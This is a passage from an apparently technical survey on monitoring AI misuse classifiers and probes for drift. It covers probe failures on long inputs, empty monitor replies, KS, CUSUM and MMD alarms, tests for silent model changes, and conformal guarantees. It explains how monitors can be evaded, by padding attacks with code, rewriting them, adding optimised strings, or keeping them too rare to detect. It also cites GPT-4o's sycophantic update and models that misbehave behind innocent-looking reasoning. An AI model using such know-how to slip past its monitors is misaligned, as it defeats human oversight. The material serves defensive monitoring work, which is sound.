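| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by learned attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest single tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest attention-weighted average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted average, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |

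Averaging fails when a prompt contains far more code than request, because the code tokens dominate the average. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request has a logit of 5 and each token of ordinary code has a logit of −3. With 50 tokens of code, the average is 2.3, and the probe classifies the prompt as harmful with 91% confidence. With 900,000 tokens of code, the average is almost exactly −3, and the probe classifies the prompt as harmless with 95% confidence, as it would without the request.

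Taking the highest score avoids this but raises more false alarms, because a longer input gives more chances for a stray high score. If one token in a million scores high by accident, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of containing one. For 900,000 tokens, the chance is 59%, assuming the accidents are independent. Averaging over a window of ten tokens before taking the maximum reduces the effect of a single stray token. Kramár and colleagues chose this design for their later experiments. Training on long inputs worked about as well but made training 22 times as expensive.

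The chosen probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another AI model had rewritten. Using a language model as the monitor did not reliably solve the length problem either. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of the long attacks, but the smaller Flash Lite missed 55%.

The experiment measured error rates but not calibration. Confidence still matters, because Kramár and colleagues also tested a system in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash handling 8% of the inputs, this system had a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. The language model can correct the probe's mistakes only on inputs with uncertain scores. A probe that averages over all tokens would give a long attack nearly the same score as ordinary code,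 so the attack would never reach the language model.

### When the monitor returns no score

Language models used as monitors can also fail because their output is limited. Reasoning models use part of that limit for hidden reasoning. If they reach it before answering, they return an empty reply, and the software around them may fill in a default score.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, asked three reasoning models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate the risk of each of 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts with a single number. With a limit of 16 tokens, none returned a valid score for any prompt. With a limit of 500 tokens, each model returned 99 or 100 valid scores, which perfectly separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

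Leong discovered the problem by accident in an earlier test of 31 models. Twelve seemed to rate every prompt as maximally dangerous, which he first attributed to their training. His software had actually turned empty replies into a score of 1.0, which indicates complete certainty that a prompt is unsafe. That default produces false alarms, which people notice. A default of 0 would let every attack through with the same apparent certainty, though Leong did not find a deployed system that uses it.

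A limit can also be long enough for harmless prompts but too short for harmful ones. For o3, half of the replies were valid at about 46 tokens for harmless prompts and about 117 for harmful ones. At 80 tokens, only 13% of the harmful prompts got a score, while Leong's fitted curve implies that almost all harmless ones would. A developer who tested the limit on ordinary traffic would therefore see nothing wrong. The harmful prompts also had extra text attached, so they may not have needed more tokens because they were harmful, and Leong measured the difference only on o3.

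Leong recommends treating an empty reply as a failure of the monitor. An operator who records these failures separately can count them without knowing any correct labels. If the software replaces them with a default score, they look like ordinary verdicts.

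## Alarms that watch scores and inputs without labels

An operator without correct labels can still check whether a monitor's scores or inputs have changed. A drift detector does this automatically and raises an alarm when the change is large enough. The alarm shows only that something changed, so someone has to find out whether the monitor's verdicts have become worse.

### A reference, a current window and a distance

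Most drift detectors compare the latest scores or inputs, called the current window, with a reference window, which is a sample the operator stored from a period when the monitor worked well. The detector computes a distance between the two windows and raises an alarm when the distance passes a set level.

*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) explains that a drift detector reacts quickly with small windows and gives steadier results with large ones, and that any drift it reports depends partly on where the windows begin and end. Suppose the average score rises by a hundredth of a standard deviation each day. A detector that compares today with yesterday will never find a noticeable difference. One that compares today with 100 days ago will find a full standard deviation, but it will also pick up every harmless change since then.

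To set the alarm level, the operator runs the detector on traffic without drift and picks a level that the distance rarely exceeds. The detector repeats its comparison after every new item, which gives chance many opportunities to produce a large distance, so the level has to be higher than for a single comparison. (Martingale tests, which are related to conformal methods, handle repeated checks differently.)

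The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, or KS, is a common distance between two sets of scores:

D = max over s of |F_now(s) − F_ref(s)|

Here F(s) is the share of a window's scores that are at or below s. Suppose the reference scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the current scores are 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. At s = 0.4, F is 1 for the reference window and 0.5 for the current one. This is the largest difference at any s, so D is 0.5.

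Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole vectors, such as embeddings or activations, instead of single scores. It uses a similarity function k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how close two vectors must be to count as similar. If x and x′ are different items from the reference window, and y and y′ are different items from the current one, then

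MMD² = average of k(x, x′) + average of k(y, y′) − 2 × average of k(x, y)

When both windows come from the same distribution, items are about as similar across windows as within them, and the result is close to 0. If each window is a tight cluster far from the other, the result is close to 2. MMD on the activations can detect unfamiliar inputs that get ordinary scores. The probe from the earlier example gave the activations (2, −1, 0.5) and (102, −1, −199.5) the same logit, so MMD could distinguish them but a KS alarm on the probe's scores could not.

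### Adding up small changes

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", has no current window. It adds up how far each new value exceeds what the operator expects:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − m − k)

Here x_t is the new value, m is the average in the reference data, and k is a small allowance that makes the sum shrink when nothing has changed. The detector raises an alarm when S reaches the threshold h. The table shows the detector running on eight invented scores, with m = 0.10, k = 0.05 and h = 0.40. The average score rises after the fourth item.

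| Item | Score | Score − 0.15 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.30 | +0.15 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.25 | +0.10 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.20 | +0.05 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.30 | +0.15 | 0.45 (alarm) |

None of these scores is unusual enough to notice on its own, but the sum reaches the alarm level four items after the change. The delay is roughly h divided by how far the rise exceeds the allowance, here 0.40/0.11, or about 3.6 items. If the average rises by less than the allowance, the sum keeps falling back to zero and reaches the alarm level only by chance. This version detects only rising scores, so an operator who worries that harmful items have started to score as safe needs a second sum to detect falling scores.

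### Eight hundred simulated shifts

Testing a drift detector requires knowing when the drift began. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that researchers usually don't know this for real data, and that artificial drift is often unrealistic. Leong used artificial drift in a large test of KS alarms on four safety classifiers: a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, Text-Moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma.

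Each run began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 prompts from one of five collections. The collections were paraphrases of harmful prompts, harmful prompts in mixed language, harmful passages inside long texts, published jailbreaks, and harmful prompts followed by a string of characters optimised to fool a classifier. The first 100 or 200 scores served as the reference. Using 20 random seeds for each combination gave 800 runs.

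Every run eventually raised an alarm, but Leong counted an alarm as valid only if it came after the switch and a paired run of harmless prompts raised no alarm. In 694 runs (86.8%), the alarm met both conditions. With the smaller window of 100 scores, the alarm came 39.7 items after the switch on average, when about 40 of those scores came from the new prompts.

How quickly the alarm detected a shift depended on the combination of classifier and shift. With Llama Guard 3, it took 94 items on mixed-language prompts and 28 on prompts with optimised strings. With DeBERTa, it took 32 and 37 items, respectively. An operator therefore can't assume that an alarm that works well with one classifier will work as well with another.

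The false-alarm rate per run of 500 harmless prompts ranged from 2% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. At 100,000 prompts a day, that would mean roughly 4 to 19 false alarms daily. The estimates are rough because Leong used the same 500 prompts for every control run and included them in the data that set the alarm level.

The benchmark measures how quickly KS detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The new prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so even a classifier that recognised every harmful prompt would have set off the alarm. An alarm may also have little to do with harm. The test software cut every text after 1,000 characters, so in 200 of the 300 long texts the classifiers read only harmless filler. The alarms still went off, after 25 to 47 items on average.

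Leong also tried the opposite case, using 22 harmful prompts with added strings that had made DeBERTa score them as safe. The alarm on DeBERTa's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs, perhaps partly because 22 prompts are too few to change a window of 100 or 200 scores much. Llama Guard 3 gave most of the same prompts high scores, but the alarm on its scores detected them in only 14 of 40 runs.

Sandoval and Topcu steadily raised the share of simulated attacks from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. A KS alarm on Llama Guard 3's scores went off in all 100 runs with attacks and in none of the 90 runs without them. The median share of attacks at the first alarm was 13.4%, by which time about 570 attack items would have arrived. Their own alarm, which watches estimated correctness, went off earlier, at 11.5%, but it also went off in 14 of the runs without attacks.

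### Why one item in a thousand stays invisible

Leong used a simulation to find the smallest share of changed traffic that each kind of alarm could detect in at least 80% of runs. The simulation drew scores from a normal distribution that was fitted to DeBERTa's scores on the paraphrased prompts and cut off at the ends of the scale. It also included EWMA, an average that gives recent scores more weight.

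| Detector | Smallest share detected | Items needed at that share | Items needed at a 12% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS, window of 100 | 20% | 365 | 1,421 (in the 55% of runs that detected it) |
| CUSUM | 4% | 931 | 88 |
| EWMA | 4% | 917 | 97 |

CUSUM and EWMA may be able to detect shares below 4%, the smallest tested. Their advantage is less certain on real traffic, because the simulated traffic was uniform and the detectors started at the moment of the change.

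KS can miss changes that affect only a small share of the scores. If a share p of the scores changes and the rest stay the same, the underlying difference D is at most p. Even without drift, a single comparison of two windows of n scores each gives a measured D above 1.36 × √(2/n) about one time in twenty. For n = 100, this threshold is 0.19, so a change that affects less than about a fifth of the traffic is hard to distinguish from chance.

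A larger reference window helps somewhat. In one of Leong's tests, increasing the reference from 100 scores to 500 lowered the alarm level from 0.29 to 0.19. With 30% of the traffic changed, the alarm then detected the change in all ten streams instead of four.

If one item in a thousand is bad and the monitor begins to miss all of them, the underlying difference D is at most 0.001. For chance differences to be that small, each window would need about 3.7 million scores. At 100,000 requests a day, filling one window would take 37 days, and ordinary traffic would probably change by much more than 0.1% in that time.

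CUSUM has the same difficulty. The failure changes the average score by at most 0.001, far less than the allowance of 0.05 in the worked example. A smaller allowance would make the detector more sensitive to this failure, but also to small harmless changes. As a rule of thumb, the amount of data needed to detect a change in an average is inversely proportional to the square of the change's size. A change of 0.1% is 40 times smaller than one of 4%, so detecting it would take about 1.5 million items instead of 931.

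If one item in a thousand has changed, a window of 100 items has only a 9.5% chance of containing any changed item. Windows without one look the same as they did before the change, so whatever statistic the detector uses, its chance of raising an alarm can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most 9.5 percentage points. An operator can improve the chance of detection by watching a narrower stream, such as prompts about one dangerous subject, if changed items are more common there.

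### What no label-free alarm can detect

Even with unlimited data, an alarm that watches only scores and inputs cannot detect a change in the correct labels alone. Suppose a developer's users send two kinds of request, equally often, and the developer rewrites its rules. The correct labels may change, but if users keep sending the same requests in the same proportions, the inputs and the monitor's scores will look the same as before.

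| Request | Monitor's score | Correct label before | Correct label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to grow bacteria in a school laboratory | 0.9 | Harmful | Harmless |
| How to find a stranger's home address | 0.1 | Harmless | Harmful |

The monitor goes from always right to always wrong. A label-free alarm is a fixed rule that takes requests and scores and returns "alarm" or "no alarm". The requests and scores have the same distribution before and after the change, so the rule is equally likely to return "alarm" before and after it. Its detection rate therefore equals its false-alarm rate, which is no better than setting off alarms at random. This holds for any such rule, including one that reads the full text or the activations.

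In this example, the developer knows that it changed the rules, but it gets no notice when a model starts to misbehave while writing the same innocent-looking reasoning as before.

According to *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023), inputs drift if and only if they are statistically dependent on time, meaning that an item gives some clue about when it arrived. In the example, neither request gives any clue about whether it came before or after the new rules, so an alarm that watches inputs has no drift to detect.

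In *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, Sanderink (2026) proves a version of this limit for alarms that combine a model's error estimates for individual items. One experiment tested an alarm that combined the estimates for 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. When the images were distorted, the alarm detected the change with an AUC of 0.955. When only the labels changed, the AUC was exactly 0.500, as it had to be, because the same images always produce the same estimates. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) also reports exactly zero change in all its label-free measures when only the labels changed.

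### Assumptions that make detection possible

Many real meaning shifts also change the inputs, which gives an alarm something to detect. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) explains that a label-free detector can find a change in labels only if the inputs change too. For instance, a new jailbreak may have unusual wording. The operator can only assume that this link exists, because an attacker who knows about the alarm can try to keep the wording ordinary.

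Another useful assumption is pure class-mix shift, where only the share of bad items changes. The monitor then keeps its recall and false-positive rate, so the share of items it flags reveals the share π that is bad:

share flagged = recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π)

In the earlier table of error counts, the monitor had a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flagged 1,090 of 100,100 items, which gives the correct π of 0.1%. After drift, it flagged 1,030, and the formula gives a π of 0.03%. There were as many attacks as before, but recall had fallen by two-thirds. An operator who trusted the assumption would wrongly conclude that two-thirds of the attacks had stopped.

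Guillory and colleagues used average confidence to estimate accuracy. The estimate is correct if the monitor is still calibrated on current traffic. Sandoval and Topcu prove this for their correctness estimates, but point out that drift erodes the calibration the result depends on. Comparing the monitor with a second one doesn't avoid the general limit either, because both sets of scores come from the same unlabelled inputs.

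The surest way around the limit is to get some labels, even incomplete ones. Sanderink's ranking model predicts returns over 20 trading days. Alarms that combined its error estimates were barely better than chance at identifying bad days, with an AUC of about 0.55. A CUSUM alarm that used the actual returns from part of that period reached 0.796. Such early outcomes are rarely available automatically to a misuse monitor, so people usually have to provide the labels.

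### Alarms without a problem

A drift detector can also raise an alarm when the monitor still works as well as before. Leong tested this with a mixture of harmless prompts that included conversations, code and creative writing. The KS alarm's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% because scores differed slightly between sources. Resetting the alarm level on a representative sample of the mixture brought the rate down to 2.6%.

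It is unclear whether CUSUM copes better with mixed traffic. Its false-alarm rate rose to nearly 100% in one run of the experiment but barely changed in another, from 6.1% to 6.6%. Leong did not resolve this conflict, so the 4% sensitivity from the simulation is not yet a reason to rely on CUSUM in service.

MMD is more sensitive but can have the same problem. On the four classifiers' embeddings, it detected all 120 of Leong's shifted streams as soon as its window was full. It raised false alarms in 0% to 10% of windows without drift, depending on the classifier. Because it reacts to any change in the embeddings, it may go off when users take up a new topic that the monitor handles well.

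Some harmless changes come back regularly. Hinder and colleagues call this reoccurring drift and give seasonal patterns as an example. A reference window from the summer may cause alarms every autumn when students return, unless the operator keeps a separate reference for term time.

False alarms waste money and attention. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) warns that mistaking a harmless input shift for a harmful one can lead to unnecessary labelling and retraining. The operator may not notice the mistake, because retraining on recent data often improves a classifier anyway. Gower-Winter and colleagues point out that detectors that go off more often tend to produce better classifiers, up to a point, probably because they trigger more retraining. So an improvement after an alarm doesn't prove that the detector found real drift.

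Watching how the monitor uses its inputs can reduce irrelevant alarms. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) compares how much each input feature contributes to the model's predictions on old and new data. If a feature that the model ignores changes, its contribution stays at zero. The method still can't detect a pure meaning shift, because the contributions depend only on the inputs and the model.

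### When the classifier adapts before the alarm

If correct labels arrive quickly, an operator can run CUSUM on actual errors, with x_t equal to 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a correct one. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) found in *The Blind Spot Paradox* that even this alarm can fail when the classifier learns from the same labels.

The model studied was an adaptive random forest, a group of ten decision trees that learn from every labelled item. The forest also replaces a tree when it detects a change in that tree's errors. After a sudden change in the data, the forest makes more errors and the CUSUM grows. But the forest soon relearns, and its error rate falls. If this happens before the CUSUM reaches the alarm level, the CUSUM shrinks again and the operator gets no alarm.

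A larger change can be harder to detect because the forest adapts to it faster. Suppose the alarm subtracts an allowance of 0.01 per item and goes off when its running sum passes 25. If a change raises the error rate by 25 percentage points, the sum grows by an average of 0.24 per item, so the alarm needs about 104 items. If the forest takes 137 items to recover, the sum reaches 33 and the alarm goes off. A rise of 50 points adds 0.49 per item, but if the forest recovers in 39 items, the sum only reaches 19 and the alarm doesn't go off.

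The recovery times in this example are invented to match the peaks that Minato and colleagues measured. Those peaks were about 33 when the error rate rose by 19 to 25 points and 19 when it rose by 50. With the alarm level set at 25, their detector missed 8% of the changes that raised the error rate by 33 points and 96% of those that raised it by 50.

On simulated financial data, a closely related alarm detected none of 1,080 changes when it watched the adaptive forest, but 932 when it watched a single tree without this kind of adaptation. In a separate experiment, ordinary learning in the existing trees accounted for 98.6% of the reduction in errors from adaptation, so replacing trees was not the main cause of the difference.

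The available fixes all have drawbacks. With a forest that lacked the adaptive mechanism, the alarm detected 913 of the 1,080 changes, but in another test that forest's accuracy after the most severe change was about 24 points lower than the adaptive forest's. Detectors that compare windows of errors instead of adding errors up found nearly all the changes in the financial data, where the classifier made no errors before the change. On data with some ordinary errors, one of these detectors raised 8 or 9 false alarms per thousand items. An alarm on the inputs avoids the problem because it doesn't use errors, but it can't detect a change that affects only the labels.

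A missed alarm does less harm if the classifier has really recovered, but the operator still doesn't learn that attackers have changed their methods, and nobody reviews the errors made before the recovery. Minato and colleagues tested only tree-based classifiers with immediate, correct labels and left neural networks to future work.

A monitor that retrains on its own labels, like the self-trained jailbreak detector of Piet and colleagues, can make its errors harder to detect. Its verdicts agree with its labels even where both are wrong, so an alarm that counts disagreements between the two will miss those errors.

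## Testing whether the monitored model has changed

An operator can distinguish a change in the model from a change in its users by sending the model the same prompts at regular intervals. Because the prompts stay the same, a change in the probability distribution of the answers means that something in the system that produces them has changed.

A developer knows when it ships a new version, but it may not know that a server fault has altered the model's answers. A company that monitors a model it rents knows even less. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model a provider serves may not be the one described in its compliance documents. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) adds that after such a change, nothing in an old audit result shows that the result is out of date.

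### Comparing samples of text

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so two different answers to one prompt don't prove that the model has changed. The operator has to compare many answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) does this with MMD, the distance that some drift alarms use on embeddings. It measures similarity by counting the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose two old answers agree at 12 positions on average, two new answers also agree at 12, and an old answer agrees with a new one at 9. The distance is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. For an unchanged model, it would be close to 0.

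A permutation test shows how large a distance chance alone can produce. It pools the old and new answers, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and computes the distance between the groups each time. If the distance between the actual old and new answers is larger than 95% of these random distances, the test reports a change.

Gao and colleagues tested for model changes with 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and sampled ten answers per prompt. The test needs only the text of the answers. It detected quantised models and watermarked models (whose text carries a hidden statistical mark) with a median success rate of 77.4%, but it was much weaker when the only difference was storing weights in 16 bits instead of 32. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code. General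 prompts can therefore reveal changes that the developer made for an unrelated purpose.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports much worse results for the same test. The test's detection rate on quantised versions of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%.

### Reading the log-probabilities

Some services return the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the text, which contain far more information than the sampled token alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", ask for one token of output, and repeat this ten times. They average each token's log-probability over the ten requests. Their test statistic is the absolute difference between the old and new averages, averaged over all tokens. If the averages for two tokens go from −0.50 and −1.20 to −0.55 and −1.05, the statistic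 is (0.05 + 0.15)/2 = 0.10.

A permutation test is needed here too, because log-probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same. They depend slightly on which other requests the server is processing.

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered copies of a model by fine-tuning it on 1 to 512 examples, deleting some of its weights or adding noise to them. Log-probability tracking reliably detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning and the deletion of 0.1% of the weights. Model equality testing reliably detected deletion only when half of the weights were removed.

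All the methods had trouble with LoRA fine-tuning. In one small model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step did. It is unclear whether updates that small could damage probes the way LoRA did in Duan's tests.

Limited access is the main obstacle to testing. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter (each endpoint is one model served by one provider), and only 23% returned log-probabilities.

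### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that achieves similar sensitivity from output tokens alone. It uses prompts for which the model's two most likely next tokens have almost the same logit.

A model divides its logits by a temperature T before it picks a token. With only two candidates, A and B, the probability of A is 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)), where g is A's logit minus B's. Suppose an update raises A's logit by 0.02. The table shows how often the model picks A before and after the update on two prompts, one where A and B started with equal logits and one where A's logit started 2 higher.

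| Temperature | Tied prompt | Prompt with a clear favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.5% | 88.1% → 88.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 55.0% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 88.1% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

At temperature 1, an operator would need more than 150,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of noticing the change on the tied prompt. At 0.01, about 20 would be enough. Lowering the temperature has the opposite effect on the prompt with a clear favourite, where the model gives the same answer every time and the operator can't detect the update. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for almost any small change grows without limit if the top tokens are tied, and falls to zero if they aren't.

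Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and small fluctuations in a server's calculations make near-ties behave like exact ones. To find prompts that produce near-ties, the researchers send very short inputs three times each at temperature 0 and keep those that produce more than one answer. They found at least one such prompt on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they counted models that must reason before answering.

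The test compares 50 recorded answers to each of five such prompts with three new answers collected later. It measures the change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new answer frequencies. If a prompt used to produce two tokens equally often and now produces the same one three times out of three, the distance is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5. An unchanged model would also do this a quarter of the time on one prompt, but only about one time in a thousand on all five, so the test averages over several prompts.

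The next table compares the methods on TinyChange. AUC here is the chance that comparing a model with an altered copy gives a larger statistic than comparing the model with itself. The costs cover the new requests in 1,000 tests. They are calculated from the token counts and yearly costs in the two papers, which use the same GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | What the tester must see | Models in the benchmark | AUC | Cost of 1,000 tests |
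|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning 100 algebra questions | Text | 5 | 0.878 | $370 |
| Model equality testing, temperature 1 | Text | 5 | 0.670 | $160 |
| Model equality testing, temperature 0 | Text | 9 | 0.88 | $8 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 5 | 0.915 | $0.16 |
| B3IT | One output token | 9 | 0.90 | $0.25 |

The nine-model version of the benchmark also has a wider range of changes, so small differences in AUC between the versions mean little. B3IT's AUC was 0.87 on single-step fine-tuning. The published yearly cost of hourly monitoring is $0.14 for log-probability tracking with one request an hour, and about $2.20 for B3IT with a full test of 15 requests an hour.

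With B3IT, the operator may have to search for new prompts after each large change, because a prompt that is nearly tied on one model is hardly more likely than any other to be nearly tied on a different model. The method in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the same prompts for every model, but each test takes 800 short requests.

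### What the tests found on commercial services

Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven produced a different distribution of answers than the weights Meta had published. Some differed from the published model as much as an entirely different model would have.

Chauvin and colleagues used log-probabilities to track 189 endpoints for up to several months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected models with public weights, which users might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

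Chauvin and colleagues used B3IT to find lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. The endpoints and the criteria were different, so the higher rate doesn't show that providers now change their models more often. One of the eight changes appears in the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer one with 14 billion.

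Other changes do not involve the model's weights. When Leshin and colleagues' system flagged a change at the provider Parasail, the company confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. At another provider, DeepInfra, nearly every test of one model in November 2025 raised an alarm, so an operator there would have learned only that the service was always somewhat unstable.

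### Changes that developers' own checks missed

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI ran before deployment tracked sycophancy. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

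A same-prompt test would have added little here, because OpenAI knew that its model had changed, and a large test statistic would not have shown that the model had become more sycophantic.

Anthropic's problems in 2025 were closer to what these tests are meant to detect, because the change in the model's behaviour was unintended. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) says that one of them lasted from 5 August to 4 September and that detailed reports from users helped to find the bugs. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

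Even a sensitive test can miss a fault that affects few requests. At the peak, 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were affected, but for most of August the share was small. If a fault hits 1% of requests at random, a test with 15 requests has a 14% chance of including at least one affected answer. At 16%, the chance is 93%, though a single odd answer may not raise an alarm.

A test has to reach the part of the system that changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a month of complaints to three changes in its coding product and related tools. The changes did not affect the API, through which other companies' software uses the model, so testing the API would not have detected them. One change deleted the model's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a test that sent fresh prompts through the coding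 product would have missed it. Another change, an instruction to keep answers short, passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader set of evaluations revealed a 3% drop on one of them.

### A changed model and a working monitor

A detected change doesn't show that the monitor has become worse. Frozen probes often ranked prompts just as well after real updates, and a text classifier that reads only users' prompts is unaffected by a new model. The size of the change is also a weak guide to its effects. Gao and colleagues' measure of the distance between models accounted for only 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on coding problems.

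Changes in settings or software can also make the tests report a change. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask a model to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, and compare how often it picks each option. An audit takes 250 requests and costs at most five cents. For some models, the test reported a difference after a minor change in configuration, even though the model was the same. Miao and colleagues also note that a dishonest provider could recognise the test prompts and send only those to the advertised model.

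A result of "no change" is limited too, because an unchanged model can still receive new kinds of traffic. The jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues froze got worse because the prompts changed, which no test of the monitored model would have detected.

### Rerunning a labelled set after each change

The operator can run a bridging check to find out whether a change has harmed the monitor. The operator keeps a fixed set of labelled prompts, runs them through the new model and the old monitor, and compares the verdicts with those from before the change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes a similar rule for any software that depends on a language model. If an update fails set safety and performance standards, automatic checks block it until someone has reviewed it.

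Suppose the set contains 500 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts. Before the update, the monitor flags 450 of the harmful prompts and 20 of the harmless ones. Afterwards, it flags 455 harmful prompts and 60 harmless ones. Recall has only risen from 90% to 91%, but the false-positive rate has tripled from 1% to 3%. If the AUC is the same as before, the operator can probably correct this by raising the threshold. If the AUC has fallen, the monitor may need refitting.

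The set of harmless prompts has to be large enough to measure rare errors. With 200 prompts and a false-positive rate of 1%, the operator expects two false alarms, and a rise to four could easily be chance. With 2,000 prompts, a rise from 20 to 40 would be hard to explain by chance. Shire and Kim often found increases of this size after real updates, so a small set could miss a common problem.

Old labels can also become wrong if the monitor judges replies or looks for deception, because the correct label then depends on what the new model does. Someone has to label the new model's outputs, and a check on deception needs cases in which the new model lies. Labels for a monitor that looks for harmful requests remain valid, since a request for dangerous instructions is still harmful after an update.

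Test scores from an earlier release cannot replace a new run. *The Moving Target* (2026) ran the same 200 test items on successive releases of four families of open models. Average scores changed by 6 to 9 percentage points between releases, and the paper recommends a new audit for each major release. Those scores measured the models' own behaviour, so a monitor's error rates may change by more or less.

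A bridging check covers only the kinds of failure that someone thought to include. OpenAI could have rerun every evaluation it had on the GPT-4o update and still found no sycophancy, because none of them measured it. Feng and colleagues' text classifier missed most unsafe conversations of the kinds withheld from its training. Its recall on a fixed set of familiar cases would stay high even if most real misuse had shifted to those kinds.

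## Conformal methods and what they guarantee under drift

An operator can also use a set of labelled examples to put a guaranteed limit on a monitor's error rate. Conformal prediction does this by replacing each verdict with a prediction set, which contains every label that is plausible given the monitor's score. For a misuse monitor, the set can contain "harmful", "harmless", both labels or neither. The operator can act on an item when its set contains one label and send the other items to a human reviewer. Coverage is the share of items whose true label is in their prediction set.

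### Ten scores and a threshold

Split conformal prediction needs a calibration set of labelled items that the developer didn't use to train the monitor. Each item gets a nonconformity score, which is high when the monitor gives the true label a low probability. A simple score is 1 minus that probability, so a harmful prompt that the monitor rates 95% likely to be harmful scores 0.05.

Suppose ten calibration prompts have these scores, in order:

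0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.40, 0.70

With n scores and a target coverage of 1 − α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. With ten scores and a target of 80%, 0.8 × 11 is 8.8, so the threshold is the ninth smallest score, 0.40. For 90%, it is the tenth, 0.70. For 95%, k is 11, and since there is no eleventh score, the threshold is infinite and every prediction set contains both labels.

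For a new prompt, the operator scores each label as if it were the true one and keeps the labels that score at or below the threshold.

| Monitor's probability of "harmful" | Score for "harmful" | Score for "harmless" | Set at 80% | Set at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | harmful | harmful |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | empty | both |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | harmless | harmless |

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2023) states that if the calibration items and the new item are exchangeable, coverage is guaranteed to be at least 1 − α and, if no scores are tied, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

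Exchangeability means that every ordering of the items is equally likely. So when the new prompt's score for its true label, which the operator doesn't know, is ranked with the ten calibration scores, it is equally likely to have any of the eleven ranks. At the 80% target, the set misses the true label only if the new score ranks tenth or eleventh. The chance of that is 2/11, so coverage is 81.8%.

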